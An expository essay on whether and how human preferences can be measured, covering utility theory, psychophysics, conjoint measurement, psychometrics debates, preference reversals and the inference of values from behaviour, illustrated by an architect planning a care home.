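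According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, utilities that describe all her choices exist if her preferences meet four conditions:

- For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the draw is identical.

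The theorem fixes the utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so replacing every utility u by 2u + 10 gives an equally valid set of utilities.

| Room | u | 2u + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| By the bins | 0 | 10 |
| Back | 35 | 80 |
| Large | 70 | 150 |
| Sunny | 100 | 210 |

The 70 per cent draw for the sunny room is now worth 0.7 × 210 + 0.3 × 10 = 150, which is again the value of the large room. Because the chances in any draw add up to 1, its new average is always twice the old one plus 10, so whichever option had the higher average still does. Ratios of differences also stay the same. The step from the back room to the large room was 35 and the step from the large room to the sunny one was 30. They are now 70 and 60, so the ratio is still 7 to 6.

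But on the old scale the large room scored 70 and the back room 35, so the large room looked twice as good. On the new scale they score 150 and 80, a ratio of less than 1.9. Nothing about the resident has changed, so "twice as good" came from the architect's choice of zero. She gave the room by the bins a zero only because it was the worst on offer. If the charity added a damp cellar to the list, she would have to move the zero.

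The resident's attitude to gambling also affects the numbers. A cautious woman might insist on a 70 per cent chance of the sunny room before giving up the large one, even if the large room seems to her only halfway between the best room and the worst. A woman who feels the same about the rooms but enjoys gambling might settle for 40 per cent. The utilities predict what each woman will choose when chance is involved, as von Neumann and Morgenstern intended, but treating them as measures of how much she wants each room requires a further assumption.

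The fourth condition often fails as well. In a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of respondents preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Yet 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is the first with every chance divided by four, so no utilities can fit someone who makes both choices. Some people might see this as a mistake and correct it if somebody pointed it out, but the architect would then be measuring their preferences after a lesson in probability.

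### Counting just noticeable steps

The size of the von Neumann–Morgenstern unit depends on which two outcomes someone picked for the ends of the scale. A unit based on the person's own perception would be less arbitrary. Gustav Fechner proposed one in 1860, the *just noticeable difference*, which is the smallest change a person can detect.

Fechner built on Ernst Weber's finding that this smallest change is roughly a constant fraction of the starting amount. Suppose a woman can only just tell 100 grams from 102. Then she can only just tell 200 grams from 204, and each noticeable step multiplies the weight by 1.02. Going from 100 grams to 200 takes 35 steps, since 1.02³⁵ is almost exactly 2, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 35. If every step adds the same amount of felt heaviness, felt heaviness grows with the logarithm of the weight.

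Fechner assumed that steps in loudness that are equally hard to notice also feel equally large, but this doesn't follow. Stevens and his colleague built the sone scale by asking listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. Both methods give a unit of loudness, but changes that are equal in one unit can be unequal in the other. Decibels are already logarithms, so on Fechner's assumption a tone gains about as much loudness between 40 and 50 decibels as between 50 and 60. On the sone scale the loudness at those three levels is roughly 1, 2 and 4, which makes the upper step twice the lower one.

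Using the smallest noticeable change as a unit raises a further problem. The woman may be unable to tell 100 grams from 101, or 101 from 102, and still be able to tell 100 from 102. If "feels the same" meant "has the same amount of feeling", 100 grams would have to feel the same as 102. Experimenters deal with this by repeating the comparison and defining the threshold as the change that people detect in, for example, three out of four trials. This works, but the experimenter chooses that proportion.

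Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist, extended the idea from sensation to pleasure in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He took a just perceivable increase in pleasure as the unit, and treated total happiness as a sum over people, time and degree of pleasure. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *Hedonimetry*, Edgeworth imagines "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure" that a person feels.

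If a single resident's lunch gives five steps of pleasure for two hours, it comes to ten step-hours. An afternoon in the garden that gives two steps for six hours comes to twelve, so it ranks above the lunch. But this assumes that the steps are equal. If the fourth and fifth steps each count double, the lunch comes to fourteen and ranks higher.

Edgeworth's unit has a worse difficulty. Suppose a resident learns to notice finer differences between teas. There are now more noticeable steps between the worst tea and the best, so the two are further apart by Edgeworth's count, although each may taste no better or worse than before. An experimenter can use a balance to check how finely a person discriminates between weights, but no such instrument exists for pleasure. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could tell whether a higher count reflects a larger pleasure or finer discrimination. The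 same difficulty arises when comparing two people, because their steps may differ in size.

### Two drives in conflict

We may be able to learn something about how strong wants are without a unit to measure them in. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold describe the mind as a set of "governors" that work a little like thermostats. Each tracks one thing, such as warmth, salt or company, and pushes harder the further that thing is from its target. They say nobody knows the units of these drives, but they think researchers can still find out which of two drives is stronger by putting them in conflict.

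Slime Mold Time Mold's example of an early step in this direction is an experiment in which fourteen men ate pizza on two occasions. The men ate about 1,500 calories on average when asked to stop once comfortably full, and more than 3,000 when asked to continue until they couldn't eat another bite. For one man, the second amount was almost three times the first. They suggest that his drive to stop eating is weaker than usual, though they also think a wish to please the researchers played a part.

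Calories are measured on a ratio scale, so the men did eat twice as much, but it doesn't follow that anything in their minds doubled. Although the researchers have a precise measure of the pizza eaten, they can at most rank hunger from less to more.

A cleaner comparison would be to keep a volunteer from both food and sleep for 48 hours and see which he chooses. But 48 hours without food may not put him as far from the target as 48 hours without sleep. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that if he has gone 48 hours without sleep but only four without food, and still chooses to eat, that is better evidence that his drive to eat is stronger. They also say that how hard a drive pushes at a given moment depends on at least two things, its lasting strength and how far it is off target, and that nobody knows how the two combine. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published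 a general method for finding out how two factors combine when only the order of the results is known.

### Finding a unit inside a ranking

Luce and Tukey's theory, *conjoint measurement*, lets a researcher test for addition without physically combining anything. This answers the member of the British committee who wanted to know what adding sensations would mean. In *Representational measurement theory*, Luce and Suppes agree with such critics that the classical models of physical measurement mostly don't suit psychology, but think the critics were wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement is impossible.

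Suppose the architect describes nine plans to a resident, with two, four or six hours of quiet a day and one, three or five visits a week. The resident ranks the plans from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | 1 visit | 3 visits | 5 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of quiet | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 hours of quiet | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 hours of quiet | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so more quiet is better for her at any number of visits, and more visits are better at any level of quiet. This property, *single cancellation*, shows that she has an order for quiet and an order for visits, but not that either has a unit.

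For that, the architect needs to know whether she can give each amount of quiet a score and each number of visits a score so that the sums reproduce the ranking. Write q₂, q₄ and q₆ for the scores of quiet and v₁, v₃ and v₅ for the scores of visits. The resident ranks two hours with three visits (3) above four hours with one visit (2), so:

q₂ + v₃ > q₄ + v₁

She also ranks four hours with five visits (8) above six hours with three visits (7), so:

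q₄ + v₅ > q₆ + v₃

Add the two lines. Both q₄ and v₃ appear on both sides and cancel, which is why the test is called *double cancellation*, and what remains is:

q₂ + v₅ > q₆ + v₁

If the scores exist, she must rank two hours with five visits above six hours with one visit. The table passes this test because it gives the first 6 and the second 4. Adding scores of 0, 2 and 4 for the three amounts of quiet to scores of 0, 3 and 6 for the numbers of visits reproduces her whole ranking.

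Suppose she had given those last two plans the opposite ranks, so that six hours with one visit got 6 and two hours with five visits got 4. Her ranking would still be consistent, since the ranks would rise along every row and down every column. But no scores for quiet and company could be added together to reproduce it. Quiet and company might interact, as they would if she needed quiet mainly to recover from company. The architect would then have to judge each combination as a whole.

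Even if the resident passes the test, we also can't tell from nine plans whether the second pair of quiet hours is worth as much to her as the first, because scores of 0, 2 and 3.5 for quiet fit the table just as well as 0, 2 and 4. A table with more levels would narrow the range, but it would need further tests, and ranking a hundred imaginary plans would be tedious for anyone. The full theorem also assumes that some change in quiet can exactly make up for any change in visits, which no finite table can test directly. Finally, the theory assumes that she ranks the plans without mistakes. If she was tired and swapped two plans by accident, she could fail the test even though her wants do add up.

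Rizza (2025) complains that philosophers who assess measurement theory have detached it from the scientific work that motivated it. The theory has a fairly practical use for the architect, because it replaces the vague worry that people can't put numbers on quiet with a test that a resident's answers could fail.

### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists seldom ask that question. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he accuses psychometricians, who build psychological tests, of assuming that abilities, attitudes and personality traits are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. He considers this pathological because they also fail to notice that they have assumed it.

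He distinguishes precisely between order and quantity. The levels of an attribute are ordered if, of any two, one is greater, and if a level greater than a second is also greater than everything below the second. The attribute is a quantity if, in addition, any two levels add up to a third that consists entirely of those two, the sum is the same whichever level comes first, and whenever one level exceeds another, some further level makes up the difference. A ranking of residents from least to most lonely could meet the conditions for order, but it is much less clear what it would mean for Monday's loneliness to consist of Tuesday's and Wednesday's put together.

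In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell describes two tasks for anyone who claims to measure an attribute. The scientific task is to show that the attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to find a way to estimate its amount. He argues that psychologists took up the instrumental task and used Stevens's definition of measurement to excuse themselves from the scientific one. If assigning numerals by any rule is measurement, then Ruth measures something whenever she fills in a form with boxes from 1 to 10, even if the attribute isn't a quantity. Stevens would have answered that scale types exist to prevent that confusion. But psychologists often used circular reasoning to settle the scale type. They routinely rescaled test scores as one rescales temperatures, and concluded from this practice that the scores formed an interval scale.

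Psychometricians who use *item response models* have a reply. In these models, a person's answers depend partly on a hidden attribute, called a latent variable, and partly on chance. In the simplest, devised by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the chance that a person agrees with a statement depends only on her level of the attribute minus the statement's level. If the levels are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If hers is one unit higher, it is about 73 per cent, and if hers is two units higher, about 88 per cent. A loneliness questionnaire might include "I often eat alone" at a low level and "nobody would notice if I were gone" at a high one.

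Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede that Michell's charge fits older test theory and the common habit of adding up answers and calling the total a measurement. But they argue that psychometricians routinely test item response models against data and often reject them. Each test covers several assumptions at once, including that the attribute is a quantity, that only one attribute affects the answers, and that the curve has the right shape. A poor fit doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that conjoint measurement makes no allowance for error, and that adding chance to it gives the Rasch model.

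Michell rejected this defence in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), saying that his charge is against psychometricians, not models, and that the appeal to joint testing rests on a misreading of the physicist Pierre Duhem. He makes a stronger point about the tests themselves in his later paper. Psychometricians usually start with a large pool of questions and drop those that fit badly. If they drop enough, the remaining questions will fit almost any model, so a good fit is poor evidence about the attribute.

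He also presents a paradox in which better observation leads to worse measurement. If every source of error were removed from the loneliness questionnaire, each person would agree with every statement up to her own level and with none above it. The answers would put the people and the statements in order, but the percentages would be gone, and the unit with them. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they vanish when it clears. She would suspect that the haze had produced them.

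The paradox is good, but it doesn't show that the quantity was never there. Suppose a kitchen scale does nothing except beep when the load exceeds one kilogram. If it is perfectly steady, the cook learns only whether a bag of flour is over or under. If it trembles a little, a bag just under a kilogram will set it off more often than a much lighter one, and she can judge from how often it beeps roughly how far under the bag is. The error helps her estimate a real quantity, but she already knows from other evidence that weight is a quantity, and she also needs to know how the scale trembles. Michell complains that psychologists know neither of these things about loneliness.

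Borsboom and Mellenbergh's best argument is that a real quantity might fail the double-cancellation test. In their example, very intelligent people find one of two questions harder because they look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended, while everyone else finds the other question harder. Intelligence and difficulty then don't simply add, though both questions still reveal something about intelligence. Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that if an attribute exists independently of the test, measuring it means finding where people stand on it, whether or not the answers have an additive pattern.

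That seems right about a failed test, which is evidence against a simple sum but not necessarily against a quantity. But it gives no positive reason to think that loneliness or desire is a quantity. For that, Michell wants a psychological theory that explains what makes one level twice another, and he says no such theory exists. He seems to ask for rather a lot, since people made useful thermometers long before they understood heat, though they could at least check one thermometer against another.

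The argument about adding up answers continues in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, where Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) reply to critics of their earlier article on the merits of the simple sum score. Borsboom now defends a version of the practice that he and Mellenbergh had criticised when people adopted it without justification. Michell mentions that order is enough for many uses of tests. An architect who wants to know which of two residents is more at risk of loneliness needs only an order. To claim that moving the kitchen halved their loneliness, she would need a ratio scale, which she doesn't have.

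### Wants as arrows

Suppose, though, that a resident's answers pass every test and the architect has scores for quiet and company in a common unit. She may then be tempted to draw the resident's wants as arrows, or *vectors*, so that she can add them and measure the angles between them. Part of this is harmless. A change to a plan can be a vector, since two more hours of quiet and one more visit are amounts of things with ordinary units. To treat the wants themselves as vectors, she has to assume much more:

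- Any two wants add up to a third want, in whichever order she adds them.
- She can multiply any want by any number, including a negative one, and doubling a sum gives the same result as doubling each part.
- There is a set of axes on which every want has exactly one set of amounts.
- There is a rule for which axes stand at right angles and how their units compare, since without one an angle means nothing.

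Ordinary wants are hard to fit to each of these. A resident may want a cat and want a dog but dread having both. Doubling a want for tea could mean wanting the same cup twice as much or wanting two cups, and many people who want one cup don't want two. The opposite of wanting a visit might be wanting to be left alone or wanting today's visitor to go home. A want for "some peace" could lie along several axes at once, and the resident may not know which.

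The pulls a person feels don't add as vectors the way physical forces do. A boat pulled north with a force of 3 and east with a force of 4 moves as if under a single force of 5 in a direction between them. A resident who feels pulled towards the garden door with strength 3 and towards the television with strength 4 watches television, or goes out first and comes back for the news, rather than walking in a direction between the two.

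The psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose papers are collected in *Field Theory in Social Science* (1964), tried in the 1930s to use such forces in psychology. He drew a person's situation as a space divided into attractive and repellent regions, with forces acting on the person towards or away from them. Each force had a direction, a strength and a point at which it acted. He used the drawings to distinguish conflicts between two attractions, conflicts between two threats, and conflicts in which one thing both attracts and repels. He also used them to predict, much as one would by adding forces, that a child caught between an unpleasant task and a punishment will try to escape sideways, away from both, so adults who rely on threats must also put up barriers.

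Lewin defined direction in such a space by the path a person would take, rather than by direction on a floor plan. If the only way into the garden is through the front door, a resident going there has to start by walking away from the garden. This definition fits behaviour better, but it gives up the fixed axes people usually use to add vectors, because locking the front door changes the direction of the garden. Lewin said in 1936 that his vector psychology would need more elaborate mathematics, some of it not yet developed.

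In 1944 the psychologist Ivan London criticised Lewin and others for borrowing terms from mathematics and physics without the structure that gives those terms their use. The criticism seems fair about vectors. To call two psychological forces vectors, one has to say how to find their sum, and to learn anything from doing so, one has to show that the sum predicts what people do. Lewin's sorting of conflicts survives, because it needs only attraction, repulsion and a few possible paths. An architect can use a drawing of this kind to see that a resident who wants company but fears being trapped in conversation would like a kitchen with two doors, and she need not add any arrows to see it. (Directions inside AI models are a different matter, because a model's internal states are lists of numbers to begin with.)

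### When only some pairs have an order

Many residents couldn't rank all nine of the architect's plans. One resident might be sure only that more quiet is better when the visits stay the same, and that more visits are better when the quiet stays the same. She can rank six hours of quiet with three visits above four hours with three visits, and she can also rank four hours with five visits above four hours with three. But she may have no preference between six hours with three visits and four hours with five. Such a ranking, which is consistent but leaves some pairs unranked, is called a *partial ordering*.

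Treating those pairs as ties would be a mistake. Suppose a better door raises the quiet in one plan from six hours to six and a half. If the two plans had been equal for her, the improved one would now be better than the other. But most likely she still can't say which she prefers, so they were not equal.

This is why no single score can represent her wants faithfully. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so scoring the pair would imply a judgment she hasn't made. She also fails von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, so the architect can't use their method. The architect could insist that she choose, but would then have to find out whether she had a preference or just wanted to end the interview.

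A partial ordering still holds a good deal of information. Nine plans make 36 pairs, and the resident's two simple rules settle 27 of them. In the other nine, one plan has more quiet and the other has more visits. All three comparisons in the double-cancellation test come from those nine. The architect can reject the plan with four hours and three visits, because three other plans are better for this resident however much they value a visit.

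The simple rules settle a smaller share of comparisons as the description gets finer. With ten levels of quiet and ten of visits, they leave 2,025 of the 4,950 pairs unsettled, or about 41 per cent, and the share approaches half as the levels increase. Michell reaches a matching result by a different argument, finding that order supplies half the structure of a quantity and addition supplies the other half. Adding respects leaves more pairs unsettled than adding levels does. If two plans differed in ten unrelated respects, such as light, warmth, privacy and distance from the shops, one of them would be better in all ten only about once in 512 cases. An architect who has only a partial ordering therefore does well to compare plans that differ in two or three respects at a time.

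## Asking people what they want and reading it from what they do

The architect needs answers from a resident before she can test whether the resident's wants are consistent, and those answers depend partly on how she asks. Residents can rate the plans, consider gambles, trade away hypothetical years of life, or choose between two plans at a time. She can also watch what they do instead of asking.

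### Ratings

On a rating scale, the resident marks each plan, perhaps from 0 for the worst home she can imagine to 10 for the best. This is quicker than comparing every pair, since nine plans need nine marks but 36 comparisons. The architect can usually trust the order of the marks more than their spacing. When Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) changed the mix of gambles people judged, the spacing of the judgments changed but the order hardly did. Similarly, a resident who marks several dreadful plans may rate the two good ones closer together near the top.

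Ratings are therefore a good way to weed out plans that a resident dislikes, especially if she tires easily, but a poor way to find out whether she values an hour of quiet as much as a visit.

### Gambles and years of life

The *standard gamble* uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method in an interview. Health researchers often score full health 1 and death 0. If someone is indifferent between living with constant back pain and having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of curing her and a 10 per cent chance of killing her, life with the pain scores 0.9.

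This suits decisions that involve risk, such as whether to offer the operation. But the answer reflects her attitude to gambling, as it did with the rooms, and she may also misjudge the probabilities. If she treats a 60 per cent chance as though it were 50, she will find 10 dollars for certain as good as a 60 per cent chance of 20, even if she values every dollar equally. An interviewer can reduce the effect of this misjudgment by using the same probabilities in every question and changing only the outcomes.

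*Time trade-off* doesn't use probabilities. The person chooses between ten years with the condition and a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years are as good to her as ten with the pain, the pain scores 0.8. The method can also score conditions she considers worse than death. Suppose two healthy years are as good to her as five healthy years followed by ten years in a condition with score v. Then 2 = 5 + 10v, so v is −0.3.

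The calculation assumes that she cares equally about every year. Suppose she gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the year before, and would accept five healthy years in place of ten with the pain. The calculation scores the pain at 0.5, but with her own weights the score should be about 0.56. She gave up the last years, which she values least, so the calculation overstates how bad she finds the pain.

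Time trade-off is useful when someone has to weigh a lasting condition against length of life, as a health service does when it divides its budget. It is of little use to the architect. She could ask Ruth how many years of life she would give up for a ramp, but Ruth might reasonably see no connection between the two.

### Choosing between two

In a *paired comparison*, the resident sees two plans and picks one. A single answer gives only an order. Repeated answers, from one person or several, give a percentage, which the *Bradley–Terry model* converts into scores. If plan A has score a and plan B has score b, the chance that someone picks A is:

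P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

As in Rasch's model of questionnaires, only the difference between the scores matters, so the architect can set any one score to zero.

Suppose people choose the sociable plan over the quiet one 75 per cent of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so e^(a − b) = 3, and the sociable plan scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the quiet plan scores higher than a cramped one by the same amount, the sociable plan should score about 2.2 higher than the cramped one, and people should choose it 90 per cent of the time. If they choose it only 70 per cent of the time, one score per plan doesn't describe the choices well. People may be comparing different pairs of plans in different respects.

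The unit of these scores depends on how inconsistent the judges are, so the scores are easy to misread. Suppose the same people are tired and tick a box at random half the time. They now choose the sociable plan in 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5 per cent of cases. The odds fall to 5 to 3 and the lead to about 0.5, although nobody wants the sociable plan any less. The ratios between leads also change. The 90 per cent win becomes 70 per cent and its lead falls from 2.2 to 0.85, which is about 1.7 times the smaller lead instead of twice it. So if one group's scores are closer together than another's, the architect cannot conclude that the group cares less.

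A figure of 75 per cent can also hide disagreement. It could come from nine residents who would always choose the sociable plan and three who would always choose the quiet one or, on average, from twelve who each have a 75 per cent chance of choosing the sociable plan. The architect can tell these cases apart by asking again a week later. The firm residents will repeat their answers, while each wavering resident has only a 62.5 per cent chance (0.75² + 0.25²) of giving the same answer twice, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

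Small groups also leave the score very uncertain. If nine of twelve people choose the sociable plan, a rough 95 per cent range for its lead is −0.2 to 2.4, so it may have no lead. With 90 of 120 independent answers in its favour, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.5. If all twelve people choose it, no finite lead fits best, because a larger lead always makes a unanimous vote more likely.

Paired comparison suits people who know which of two things they prefer but would have to make up a number if asked to rate them. AI developers use it for the same reason when they ask people to judge a chatbot's answers.

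### Watching

In the last method, the architect counts how often the residents use the lounge, without asking them anything. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, a program turns such observations into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person is presumed to want it.

Someone who almost always makes the best choice reveals little about how she ranks the alternatives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner who is guaranteed only to have "no regret", which roughly means that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can work out her favourite action in each situation but nothing more about her preferences. For example, if a resident always sits by the window, an observer can't tell whether her second choice is the sofa or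 the hall.

An observer can learn more from someone who makes mistakes than from someone who makes none, provided that she makes worse mistakes less often. If her choices follow the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption AI researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*, the paper puts a limit on the error in the inferred rewards that depends on how often she was in each situation. But according to the paper, she would fit this model perfectly only if she estimated the value of every action perfectly, which is an odd thing to assume about someone who makes mistakes.

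Watching is most useful for choices that people make often, between options they know and can reach. It may be the only method for a resident who can no longer answer questions. It would be a bad way to find out whether Ruth wants to go into her garden, because the steps keep her out either way.

### Two orders for the same two bets

If these methods measured the same wants, they should at least rank the options the same way. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that two of the simplest methods often rank them differently.

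In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between pairs of imaginary bets with similar average winnings. One pair offered a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and otherwise a loss of 1 dollar, and a big bet, with a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and otherwise a loss of 2. The averages are 3.95 and 3.94 dollars. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The results for six pairs were:

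| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the big bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the big bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet in a pair, they put a higher price on the other bet five times out of six. This was true of 127 students (73 per cent) for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness alone can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, either when choosing or when pricing. No version fitted the data. The closest one would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because the students rated their preferences as strongly when they later reversed them as when they didn't. The architect therefore can't find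 the unstable answers by asking residents how sure they are.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing. The prices fit this account. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the big bets were worth but 7 cents less than the safe ones were. When a second group named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, they overpriced the big bets much less. Reversals were also less common, but the predicted kind still occurred about twice as often as the other.

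In the third experiment, 14 students made each decision three times and played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Six students put a higher price on the big bet every time their final choice was the safe bet, and five more sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk eleven of them out of this pattern. Six gave way fairly easily, and three changed their answers only after he explained how he could exploit them. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but prices it at 4 dollars and the big bet at 7. The experimenter sells him the big bet for 7 dollars, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for 4. The student now has no bet and is 3 dollars poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. The last two students understood this and still stood by their answers.

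Economists had good reason to hope that the psychologists' methods had produced the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted when they changed the methods. Grether and Plott also reported that real incentives made reversals more common, though later theorists have questioned the measure they used. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino as well.

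Some conditions reduce preference reversals. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) found fewer reversals when people chose than when they named prices, both in markets and alone. Collins and James (2015) note that the markets changed more than the method of valuation, because people were no longer deciding by themselves. A resident choosing a room usually decides without a market that could correct her choice.

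The architect might see a similar effect if she asked residents how much rent they would pay for each room. Floor area is a number and is easy to convert into money, while morning sun isn't, so someone who would choose the sunny room might still offer more rent for the large one. If the residents will be choosing their rooms, it seems better to ask them which room they would choose.

### Built while answering, or there already

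Reversals suggest that the preference the architect is looking for may not have existed before she asked. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences during the questioning. If two equally reasonable methods put a person's preferences in different orders, he asks, "in what sense do they exist?" One student in the 1971 experiments explained that a bet's worth changed for him when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". Simon et al. (2008) also report that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

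But people whose preferences reverse may still have stable underlying values. Mellers and colleagues could explain some of their results by assuming that people kept the same values but combined them differently, adding chance and prize when they rated a bet's attractiveness and multiplying them when they priced it. Suppose someone gives a safe bet 9 for its chance of winning and 2 for its prize, and gives a big bet 3 and 7. With these same scores, the safe bet wins by 11 to 10 when the person adds them, and the big bet wins by 21 to 18 when the person multiplies them.

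The experiments also concentrated on close calls, where small differences in method matter most. A change of method is unlikely to make many residents prefer the room by the bins to the sunny one. The best reply to Slovic is therefore that some preferences are stable, and that the architect can identify them because they stay the same under a different method and in a second interview. Where the order keeps changing, she should record that the resident has no settled preference between those options. There is some support for this approach. After repetition and feedback, some experimenters found reversals in both directions about equally often, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a bias from the method. But asking people repeatedly may also help to create the preferences they later report.

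Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that measuring preferences often builds them more than it uncovers them. They propose a "building code" for doing it well, which should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. To predict which room Ruth will pick on moving day, the architect should copy the conditions of that day, including the rush. But to design a home for Ruth, the architect should give her time, a mock-up and a reminder of what each plan leaves out.

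*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial of this idea with two managers of oyster habitats. They learned the methods and practised on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Their final weights seemed free of the prominence effect, a tendency to give extra weight to the most important attribute when choosing. Two managers are too few to show that the training caused this, but the procedure is easy enough to copy.

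### Wants and mistakes in the same behaviour

Questions can shape their own answers, but what people do may not show what they want either. Ana takes a tablet on many nights and goes to the clinic every week. She may want to stop taking the tablets but give in at night, or she may want the tablets and go to the clinic only to keep her family quiet. A longer record of nights and appointments would fit both accounts equally well.

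Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which is a rule for turning wants into behaviour and includes her skills and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. So even somebody who knew how Ana would act in every possible situation could not rule out any account of what she wants.

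Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- Ana wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always gets it.
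- Ana wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always picks the worst action available.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an equally simple opposite that fits the same behaviour. If Ana's behaviour fits the explanation that she wants to recover and is fairly good at pursuing it, it also fits the explanation that she wants not to recover and is just as bad at pursuing that.

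The proof assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, and this assumption seems harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that human error has so much detail to explain, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The argument from opposites doesn't need this conjecture, and that argument is enough to show that the architect can't work out what Ana wants by looking for the simplest explanation.

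People nevertheless judge each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds very strong cards and stays in against an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. We could find out which by watching her play when she knows his hand, but only because we already assume that she wouldn't get such an easy decision wrong.

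### Assumptions that help

The architect therefore has to add an assumption to her observations. The mildest is that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This works well for occasional slips, such as a resident getting off the lift at the wrong floor, but badly for regular errors. If Ana took a tablet night after night, the architect would have to treat that as strong evidence that Ana wants it.

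A more specific assumption can help the observer interpret Ana's choices. Suppose she uses *hyperbolic discounting*, dividing the value of anything by one plus the number of half-days until it arrives. Relief tonight is worth 6 to her and a clear head the next morning is worth 10. At night the relief counts as 6 and the clear head as 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she takes the tablet. At breakfast, that coming night's relief counts as 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the next morning's clear head as 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, so she would rather not take it. Her basic values are the same at both times. With *exponential discounting*, which reduces value by a constant percentage for each half-day, her preference could not reverse in this way, and the observer would have to conclude that her wants had changed.

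Inferring people's goals from their behaviour depends heavily on an assumption about how they act on those goals, and that assumption may be wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that goals stay ambiguous even with unlimited data, and that how ambiguous they are depends on which model of behaviour the observer assumes.

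The observer also needs to know what the person believes. A resident who never uses the lift may dislike it or may think it is broken. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies how to separate goals from beliefs when people choose between two partial sequences of events. Such choices are hard to interpret because a person may choose a sequence for what she expects to happen after it.

Sometimes the observer can learn more by changing the situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose four out of five evenings in the lounge are good, but a resident experiences a quarter of the good ones as dull, so she has a good time on only 60 per cent of evenings. An unbiased resident lives in another home, where only 60 per cent of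 evenings are good. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, the observer cannot distinguish them by their choices, however long the record.

A test can expose a different bias, confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results from something she already believes is good. If the observer makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, but a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. The test can't detect the resident who finds good evenings dull, because she sees bad evenings accurately. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

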